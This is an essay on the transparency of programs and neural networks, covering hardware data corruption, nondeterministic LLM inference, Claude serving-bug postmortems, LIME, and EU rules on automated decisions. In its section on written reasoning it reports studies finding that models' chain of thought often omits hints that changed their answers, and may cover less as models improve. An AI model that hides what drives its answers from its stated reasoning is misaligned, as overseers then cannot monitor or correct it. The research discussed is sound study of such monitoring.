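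Creel's data problem concerns risk scores, which courts use in bail and sentencing decisions to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. These scores often count previous arrests. Suppose two people have each committed five offences, but police make an arrest for one in five offences where the first person lives and two in five where the second lives. On average, the first will have one arrest and the second two. A score that adds a point per arrest will rate the second person as the greater risk, although they behaved alike. Creel points out that when the chance of arrest for the same crime depends on race, the score carries that bias into sentencing.

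She argues that neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal this, and that one has to know how officials collected the data, how the data are distributed and how the software uses them. That is true, but it stretches her definition of run transparency. A perfect log of the run would accurately record "two arrests". The distortion arose years earlier, on the street, and affects every run of the program, whereas a bit flip happens in a single run. A defendant who wants to challenge the score needs the history of the data, which no record of the execution will supply.

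### Processors that miscalculate

A cosmic ray causes a one-off error, but a lasting defect in a chip can make it miscalculate now and then without crashing or raising an alarm. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported such faults in Google's data centres. It called the affected cores, the processing units on a chip, "mercurial", and found a few of them per several thousand machines. A small change to a program could greatly change how often a mercurial core miscalculated. A programmer who reorganised a loop might therefore believe she had introduced or fixed a bug, when she had only changed which circuits the program used.

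Later counts from Google are no lower. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms, and the paper treats these as lower bounds because the tests miss some defects. A summary of Meta's work in ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives a similar rate of one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays. At one fault per thousand, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about a hundred faulty ones.

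The median defective processor in Google's tests gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking. The same program on the same defective chip does not fail every time, because voltage, temperature and the chip's internal state vary. Manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the selected chips that Google sent back to them.

The wrong numbers also tend to look ordinary. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced an infinity or the special value "not a number". A program that checked only for those two values would miss nearly all the errors.

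*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs that ByteDance had found in its clusters for training language models. One program contained a line that divides a token's number by the vocabulary size and keeps the remainder, which must be smaller than that size. A defective GPU returned a number that was too large. The program crashed a few lines later, when it looked up an entry that did not exist, so the error message pointed to correct code. Engineers who saw failures like this often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug.

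The machines' own monitoring did not reveal the faults, since memory-error counts, clock speeds, temperatures and status registers looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. Knowing that a GPU had once passed its tests would not have been enough either, because pre-deployment tests caught only a quarter of the faults. 40% appeared about a year after deployment, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to wear.

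ByteDance's engineers now diagnose such faults by replay. They repeat the suspect piece of work on different groups of GPUs, with the same model, saved weights, data, software and order of communication, and look for the first place where the results differ by even one bit. The method has resolved 40 incidents. Some defective GPUs went wrong on every replay, but others did so as rarely as once in 100 million, so finding a fault can take many replays.

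More detailed monitoring slows a run down more. Checking the results after every *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, added 684% to the running time. Checking only where GPUs exchange data added 4.3%, but could not identify the operation that had failed. Heavy monitoring can also change the run itself. On two of the GPUs, it lowered the error rate, probably because it changed the timing of the instructions.

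### Why the order of additions matters

Bit-by-bit comparison works only if machines that work correctly produce identical results, and ordinary computer arithmetic makes that hard to achieve. Neural networks use *floating-point* numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. With three significant digits, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250.

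Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing. That means (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, although the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The article also reports adding up eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

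A single processor that works through a list from left to right always adds the numbers in the same order, but several processors sharing the list may not, and the order can change the result even when nothing malfunctions. Take the list 10²⁰, 0.1, −10²⁰, 0.1, whose true sum is 0.2. One processor working from left to right loses the first 0.1 to rounding, cancels the large numbers, adds the last 0.1 and returns 0.1. If two processors take half the list each, one gets 10²⁰ and the other −10²⁰, so their combined result is 0.

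### A thousand identical requests

Language models add up very long lists of numbers for every token. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The same request often produces different replies even at temperature zero, when the program always picks the most probable token and should therefore give the same reply every time.

Thinking Machines tested this by sending Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, letting each reply run to 1,000 tokens. There were 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

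Two continuations must have been almost equally probable at the first token where the replies differ, so a rounding difference could put either one ahead. After that token, every pass through the network starts from different text, and the replies can drift further apart.

The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text do not depend on which GPU core finishes first. Cores may finish in an unpredictable order and add their results in that order. Many engineers blamed this for differences between runs, but Thinking Machines found that it was not the cause. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

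The cause was the number of other requests the server was handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but in a small one this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and combines the parts, as in the example with two cores. The number of other requests can therefore change the order of the additions, even though their contents never enter the sum.

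A user who has saved the request, the model's version and every setting still lacks a full record of the run, because the batch size also helped determine the reply. The company that operates the server can log the batch size, so the same run may be transparent to the operator but not to the user.

Thinking Machines removed the effect by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. One of the harder cases was *attention*, the operation that draws information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, and choose a different number of parts when the server is busier. The new version fixes the size of the parts instead. If that size is 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

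The researchers measured how much reproducibility slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 requests on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first reproducible version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. They attributed much of the slowdown to software that nobody had yet optimised.

Reproducibility can add much less overhead in training than in serving. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per training step. This may be partly because a training job sets its own batch size, while a public server has to take requests as they arrive. Exact replay also cut the team's debugging time by 70%, and they describe bit-for-bit reproducible training as increasingly standard in the industry. For a busy public service, the overhead is still a reason to do without reproducibility.

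### Three faults in serving Claude

An operator can have most of the relevant information and still take weeks to understand what went wrong. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the faults affected these to different degrees.

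From 5 August, the routing fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as their earlier ones, so some users had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

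On 25 August a faulty configuration reached the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not report what share of requests was affected by this fault or by the remaining one, which was in a compiler.

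The compiler fault dated back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed dropped tokens and added a workaround. Before choosing a token, the software keeps only the most probable ones, typically enough for their probabilities to add up to 99% or 99.9%. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. In that 16-bit format, 0.4012 and 0.4008 round to the same value, while 32 bits keep them apart. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from the list.

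In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

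Someone who understood the trained network perfectly could not have predicted any of this from the weights, because the causes were the server a request reached, its configuration and the machine code compiled for it.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the search took so long. Its standard tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the evidence, which was in conversations that users had not reported. The mixture of symptoms, platforms and rates looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load sharing. On 9 September the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only two bugs. The full account, published eight days later, described three.

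The remedies included more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live systems and better debugging tools. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the commenter Mike Hearn objects that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one component at a time, and was simply relying more heavily on evaluations of the model. His objection has some merit, because an evaluation can show that replies have become worse without showing which component is responsible. But a unit test might have missed a bug that came and went depending on the surrounding operations.

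### A flight recorder for language models

Air crash investigators can consult a flight recorder. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that language models have no equivalent, and he wonders whether one is possible at reasonable cost. He writes that after a disaster, people may be able to establish that a model's output contributed to it, but not which instructions or internal states produced that output. They therefore learn less from the failure.

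Instructions are the easier part because an operator can log them, provided the log includes text and settings that the user never sees. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes the company had made over the previous weeks. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code requested from the model. The second added a hidden instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. One evaluation later showed that this instruction reduced performance by 3%, but a user's own copy of the conversation would not have contained it. The third introduced a bug that two unrelated internal experiments made hard to reproduce.

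Internal states take up far more room than text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 activations per token. At two bytes each, that is two megabytes per token and 400 megabytes for a 200-token reply, whose text would fit in about a kilobyte. Storing all this for every conversation would be impractical. If the software is reproducible, the operator can instead keep the text, settings and weights, and recompute the activations if an investigator asks for them.

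Schliesser's doubt about cost is therefore too strong for an operator willing to run reproducible software. Replay would not recreate a temporary hardware error, but a mismatch between the logged and replayed replies would at least show that something had gone wrong. Outsiders would still depend on the company for access, and the privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's engineers would also apply to a flight recorder.

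Interpreting the record is the harder problem. An aircraft's recorder stores quantities such as altitude and airspeed, and engineers know what these are and how they affect a flight. A model's activations come without labels, so an investigator could have the full 400-megabyte record and still not know why the model gave its answer.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to provide the labels that activations lack. A commenter on Schliesser's essay makes this point with an example from testing a model that screened stories. The model had passed a romance she thought it might reject. Its reasoning showed that it had looked for explicit sex, as instructed, and found none. From this she learned how to rewrite the instruction. She adds that nothing guarantees people will be able to understand such reasoning.

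Written reasoning is part of the run, because each token in it is the output of one pass through the network and an input to all the later ones. A bug that Anthropic described in April 2026 accidentally showed that deleting this reasoning affects what the model does next. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but it went on deleting it at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less access to its earlier reasons, and users noticed that it had become forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

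The text is still a very small part of the run. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits of information, while the imagined model above computes a million activations to produce it. Much can therefore influence an answer without appearing in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out information that changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

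Those models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If that continues, better-pretrained models will be able to do more of their reasoning in activations alone, and a log of the text may cover less of what happened in the run.

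## How the three kinds relate and which one a task needs

Creel holds that a person can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without either of the others. For example, an operator who can replay a language model's run down to the last bit may still not know which algorithm the model carries out. Increasing one kind sometimes increases another, but in her view nothing guarantees it. She is arguing partly against Humphreys, who expected that someone who had broken a program down into acceptable steps would also learn its algorithm.

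If the three kinds are independent, all eight combinations of having and lacking them should be possible. The table gives a candidate example of each, mostly from programs described above. Because opacity depends on the person, each row describes what a particular person knows about a program.

| Functional | Structural | Run | Who might be in this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The colleague who knows that `sum_to` is a loop, understands its C code and knows that the Windows run used a 32-bit total |
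| Yes | Yes | No | The author of a balloon telescope's software, who does not know that a cosmic ray flipped a bit during the flight |
| Yes | No | Yes | A programmer who recognises selection sort and can replay the run, but does not see what `if (m != i)` is for |
| Yes | No | No | The same programmer, when a user reports a wrong result but has not kept the input |
| No | No | Yes | A user who can replay a run of a long evolved program but cannot work out its rules |
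| No | No | No | The same user, when nobody saved the input |
| No | Yes | Yes | *Disputed:* the maintainer of an old climate model who can replay a run and understands how the modules affect one another, but cannot state the rules the whole model follows |
| No | Yes | No | *Disputed:* the same maintainer, when the run took place on a computer that has since been scrapped |

Functional transparency can therefore occur alone, and so can run transparency. Whether structural transparency can exist without functional transparency is much less clear.

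### Structure without the algorithm

Knowing how code carries out an algorithm seems to require knowing the algorithm, because the algorithm is not separate from how the lines of code work together. Someone who can explain how the loops in `sort` bring the smallest remaining number to each position in turn has described selection sort, even if they have never heard its name. A burglary is different. The police can know from a broken window how the burglar got in without knowing who the burglar was, because those are separate facts.

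A reader can know a program's algorithm without knowing what the algorithm computes. For example, a program can multiply two numbers by repeatedly halving the first, dropping any remainder, and doubling the second, until the first reaches 1. It then adds up the second number from every pair whose first number is odd. For 13 and 11, the pairs are 13 and 11, 6 and 22, 3 and 44, and 1 and 88, so the result is 11 + 44 + 88 = 143. A reader could understand what every line contributes without noticing that the program multiplies. This reader would still know the algorithm, which consists of the halving, doubling and adding, so the case is not a counterexample. What the algorithm computes belongs to Marr's level of computational theory.

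In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) infers that deep networks lack structural transparency because nobody can know which algorithm they implement, and he attributes this conclusion to Creel. The inference works only if structural transparency requires functional transparency, which Duede seems to assume and Creel denies.

Her own arguments do not fill the disputed rows. Against Humphreys, she points out that anyone can break a program into steps without learning its algorithm, but she calls this only a "partial" form of structural transparency. Fair's election model, which she uses against Lenhard and Winsberg, does not fill them either, because its rule is easy to state.

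The best reply on Creel's behalf starts from her remark that structural transparency means understanding how the code brings about the program's *result*. The remark does not mention an algorithm. The climate modeller in the table may have a great deal of structural knowledge but little functional knowledge. She may know what input each module takes from the others and be able to explain why a correction to the ocean module reduces tropical cloud, yet be unable to state the rules by which the model, after twenty years of kludges, turns emissions into temperatures.

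But if she understood the structure completely, she could write down everything the parts do together, and the result, however long, would describe the algorithm. Requiring a short description would make functional transparency a matter of brevity. So someone can have structural transparency without functional transparency only when their knowledge of the structure is partial. This weakens Creel's claim less than it might seem to, because people who work on large programs nearly always know the structure only partially.

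### LIME and the dumbbells with arms

Creel tests her division on two tools for making machine learning less opaque. One of them, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains a single decision. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published it in 2016. Creel discusses its use in medicine, where doctors often avoid diagnostic systems that give no reasons, even ones shown to reduce errors.

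Suppose such a system gives a patient with a sneeze, a headache and no fatigue a 70% chance of having flu. LIME would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It makes altered copies of the patient's record and asks the system for a diagnosis of each. Suppose the chance of flu is 40% without the sneeze, 50% without the headache and 80% if the patient is also tired.
2. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the real record.
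3. It fits a small linear model to the answers, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Here the sneeze adds 30 percentage points, the headache adds 20 and the absence of fatigue subtracts 10.
4. It reports the few factors with the largest effects.

Creel prints the explanation as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue => flu", which suggests that all three factors supported the diagnosis. Durán (2026) describes the same example in *Beyond Transparency* and makes clear that "no fatigue" counted against flu.

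The linear model is reliable only for patients similar to the original one. For someone with no sneeze, headache or fatigue, it would predict a 20% chance of flu, but the diagnostic system might predict 2%. Creel accepts that LIME does not reveal the system's overall rules, and that the system never builds a linear model. She still classifies LIME as a source of functional transparency, on the grounds that it shows which parts of the algorithm mattered to one decision.

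But LIME uses only inputs and outputs. Applied to the two programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to n, it would find that the total rises by about 100 for each unit of n near n = 100, whether the program used the loop or the formula. It provides knowledge of the input-output function near one point. This knowledge can rule out some algorithms, since a diagnostic system that responds to fatigue cannot be using a rule that ignores it. Creel gives the example of a list that shows toe injuries as an important sign of myopia, which would alert a doctor to a spurious correlation. But ruling out some algorithms is not enough to establish which one the system uses.

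Her other example is *feature visualization*, which produces a picture of what makes a trained network give a particular label. Google researchers described it in 2015 in connection with DeepDream, a program for generating such pictures. In Creel's account, they started with an image of random noise, made two random changes to it and checked which version the network rated closer to "dumbbell". They kept that version and repeated the process many times. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also forearms and biceps lifting them.

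The researchers concluded that the network had not fully learned the concept of a dumbbell, perhaps because its training pictures never showed one without an arm. Creel notes that this was partly a judgement about what the concept ought to include. People make dumbbells to lift them, and a photograph with an arm in it is more likely to contain a dumbbell. The usual remedy is to retrain the network with more pictures of dumbbells on their own, because it is hard to find the group of units responsible for the arms and change only those.

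Creel classifies visualization as a source of run transparency because it revealed something about the training photographs. This makes some sense, since training is a run of a program with the photographs as its input. But the picture doesn't record that run, or any run in which the network classified a real photograph. The researchers could only guess from the picture what the training set lacked, and would have had to look through the photographs to check.

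The visualization shows an input that the network scores highly as "dumbbell", which is again a fact about the input-output function. Creel says that visualization supports a high-level understanding of the features the algorithm uses, which sounds more like functional than run transparency. Neither tool fits well in the category she assigns it to. Both mainly provide knowledge of the input-output function, which is not one of her three kinds. That knowledge can still be enough to make a doctor suspicious or to show engineers what to add to a training set.

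### Choosing the kind that a task needs

Creel advises seeking the kind of transparency that the task requires, and this advice holds whichever kind these tools belong to. A short list of symptoms from the diagnostic system would help a doctor but would not tell the engineers who maintain the system which component to repair. A record of every calculation might help them, though it would be useless to the doctor.

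Choosing a kind of transparency is easiest when the purpose is clear. Someone who wants to predict the output for an untried input should look for the algorithm, and someone who wants to change the program safely needs to know its structure. The choice is harder when something has gone wrong for an unknown reason. The ByteDance engineers who searched for software bugs for weeks were seeking structural transparency, but the cause was a defective chip. They could not have known which kind they needed until they knew roughly where the fault was. In such cases it makes sense to start with the kind that is easiest to get, which often means replaying the run.

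### A refused phone contract

People affected by automated decisions also need particular kinds of knowledge. Creel mentioned the "right to explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain.

A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that CK could not afford it. When CK asked how the agency had reached this conclusion, the agency cited trade secrecy. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit.

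An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency disclosed nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

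The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The agency would also have to explain why the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

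Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let the person express her point of view and contest the decision. A formula might give a statistician functional transparency but leave CK with none. A list of every step does not show what mattered to the result, which is the defect Creel found in tracing.

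The explanation owed to CK is mostly functional because it concerns the rules, though she needs only a plain account of those that affected her. It must also provide some run transparency, because it has to cover what was "actually applied" and identify her data. A correct description of the agency's usual method would mislead her if the agency had used a different one in her case. She does not need structural transparency, because she will not be repairing the software.

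The judgment also suggests an easier way to explain a credit score. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell CK that it would have approved her at an address in the next district. This is the kind of information LIME collects, and it describes the input-output function near her case. The agency could reach the same answers for both addresses by awarding points for each address, or by looking up 100 people with similar data and refusing her if more than ten had failed to pay their bills. The statement would help CK contest the decision, but she would not learn from it which procedure the agency had applied, so it is hard to reconcile with the right as the court defined it.

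Unlike Creel's skilled users, CK also lacks technical training and faces secrecy. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. EU law therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally refused access when it would endanger a trade secret.

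### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for records and explanations. Developers must build *high-risk* systems to log events automatically while running, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. The logs contribute to run transparency, but they may not contain everything needed to replay a run exactly.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The first group includes systems that assess creditworthiness, as the law firm Cobalt notes. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt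 until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a company or authority uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also applies when a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by automated means. Knowing the main elements of a decision gives the person partial functional transparency at most, and knowing the system's role tells them about the organization that used it, not about the algorithm.

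Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the 2026 regulation postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Someone in CK's position can still use the GDPR.

### Trust without transparency

Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in trusting a program without any of the three kinds of transparency. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this view for computer simulations in 2018, calling it *computational reliabilism*, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. He holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. He counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand.

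The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm and includes performance tests, the expertise of the people who built and maintain the system, and the scientific practices they followed. To show why test scores are not enough, Durán uses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. On more than 1,850 identity photographs, it scored 0.954, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had not simply memorised the photographs.

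Durán nevertheless regards the system as unreliable. Researchers can obtain high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and an accurate model can still misdescribe the world, as Ptolemy's model of the planets did. Transparency would not have made this system reliable. Even someone who knew exactly how the network combined the distance between the eyes with the curve of the mouth would have had no good reason to call a stranger a criminal.

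This is a convincing argument that transparency is not sufficient for trust. It is harder to defend the claim that nobody needs transparency. A cosmologist who understands neither version of the Dark Energy Survey's software can trust it because the two versions agree, but they agree only because other people had the structural knowledge to correct the code. Reliability describes how a system performs over many cases. If a credit score is right about 95 people in 100, a phone company may be justified in using it, but that does not help the other five show that it was wrong about them.

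Duede argues that some uses of an opaque network require neither transparency nor confidence in its outputs. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, in which researchers come up with a claim, and the *context of justification*, in which they give reasons to believe it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream and then confirm it in the laboratory without having to show that the dream was reliable.

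His main example is from knot theory. In work published in 2021, researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its *signature*, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the two were probably connected. They then measured how strongly the network's error depended on each input and found that three geometric quantities mattered most. From these the mathematicians defined a new property, the *natural slope*, and guessed how it was related to the signature. After finding counterexamples, they revised the guess and proved the new version, which limits how far a knot's slope can be from twice its signature.

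The proof does not mention the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if the network had been wrong about every knot. Duede argues that the researchers could have found the same three quantities without measuring the importance of the network's inputs, by trying different combinations of inputs, though more slowly. This is a good reply to the objection that the measurement made the network partly transparent, because such a search would again have used only inputs and outputs.

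In Duede's other example, seismologists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. It scored 0.85 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three that seismologists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was an input or output of the network, and Duede points out that nobody has to show that the network represents them. The revised theory has to fit physical principles and predict aftershocks by itself.

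Duede accepts that opacity matters when people treat the output as the finding or act on it directly, as with a medical diagnosis. CK's credit assessment was such a case, because the score led to a refusal without an independent check. Duede's examples therefore count against Creel's broad statement that scientists, modellers and the public all need transparency, but not against her advice to match transparency to the task, because some tasks need none, as with the theorem about knots.

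Creel argues against *instrumentalism*, the policy of treating an opaque system as a black box and judging it only by its success. She agrees that a record of success matters, but thinks it isn't enough. One reason is that many scientific explanations describe parts and how they affect one another, which a list of inputs and outputs does not show. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider worried that they might learn little about new physics from a network even if it sorted collisions well.

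The other reason is that good test results can hide artefacts. If every dumbbell in the training and test photographs has an arm attached, a network can pass every test and then fail to recognise a dumbbell on a rack. Testers could expose the problem with photographs of dumbbells without arms, but they would first need a reason to suspect that the network was relying on the arms.

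## Which kinds of transparency deep neural networks lack

An engineer who suspects that a network recognises dumbbells by the arms holding them cannot check this in the source code, which contains nothing about dumbbells or arms. The same short inference program could run a network that recognises tulips, with only the file of weights changed.

A network's "code", in Creel's sense, has to include the weights as well as the inference program. Reading only the inference program to understand a particular network would be like reading only the Python interpreter, which runs every Python script, to understand a particular script. A network's algorithm is the procedure that the inference program and the weights carry out together. A run includes the input and the activations that the network computes from it.

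Some people use "the algorithm" to mean only the arithmetic of multiplying, adding, applying a fixed rule and passing the result on. In that sense, the dumbbell network and the tulip network share an algorithm that everybody knows. Much of the disagreement about whether networks are opaque comes from people using the word "algorithm" in different senses.

### A network with nine numbers

The logical operation *exclusive-or* gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single perceptron cannot compute it. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold for the perceptron to give 1 when only that weight's input is 1. The threshold could not be negative, because the perceptron must give 0 when both inputs are 0. The sum of the two weights would then also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron would wrongly give 1 when both inputs are 1.

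Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

Here `max(0, ...)` turns a negative sum into 0 and leaves any other sum alone. The −1 in the second line is a *bias*, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. The network has six weights and three biases, two of which are 0. The following program can run it:

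```
def run(x, W1, b1, W2, b2):
    h = [max(0, dot(row, x) + b) for row, b in zip(W1, b1)]
    return [dot(row, h) + b for row, b in zip(W2, b2)]
```

The function `dot` multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products. The nine weights and biases come from a separate file. With them, the program computes these values:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
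| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader can have all three kinds of transparency here. The algorithm is to count the inputs that are 1 and subtract 2 if both are. In the network's structure, `h1` holds the count, `h2` is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the weight of −2 on `h2` does the subtraction. One row of the table, together with the software and hardware used, is a record of a run.

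This knowledge also lets us work out what the network does in cases outside the table. If both inputs are 0.5, their sum is 1 and the network returns 1. Deleting the bias of −1 makes `h2` always equal `h1`, so the output is 0, −1 or −2. Changing the two output weights from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1 makes the network compute OR, and changing them to 0 and 1 makes it compute AND. None of these changes alters the inference program, so someone who has read only that program could not tell which operation the network performs.

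### The learning algorithm and the learned algorithm

Training could have produced the network's weights. Suppose training has reached the version that computes OR, and the next example has both inputs equal to 1. The activations are 2 and 1, and the output weights are 1 and −1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. It should be 0, so the error is 1. A standard learning rule, with a typical step size, lowers each output weight by 0.2 times the error times the activation that the weight multiplies. The first weight falls from 1 to 0.6, and the second from −1 to −1.2.

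The network now gets this example right, since 0.6 × 2 − 1.2 = 0. But when only one input is 1, it returns 0.6 instead of 1. Training on further examples corrects that error and partly undoes the previous correction. After many passes, the two weights settle close to 1 and −2. The complete learning algorithm also adjusts the other weights and biases, working backwards from the output.

Anyone can follow this rule without knowing how the finished network will compute exclusive-or. The network might also learn a different method:

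```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

This version measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting them. It has the same architecture as the counting network, runs on the same program and gives the same four answers. But if both inputs are 0.5, it returns 0, whereas the counting network returns 1. Training could produce either version, depending on the random starting weights, so knowing the learning algorithm and the four examples is not enough to tell which one a given file of weights contains.

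In a footnote, Creel distinguishes the learning algorithm from the algorithm the network learns, and notes that "functional transparency" can refer to either. She encourages others to add subdivisions where they help. This distinction is essential for neural networks because the two algorithms are not equally transparent. Textbooks describe the central learning rule, even if companies keep their exact settings and data private. But the algorithm a network has learned isn't in any textbook, and the company that trained the network may not know it either.

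### What changes at billions of weights

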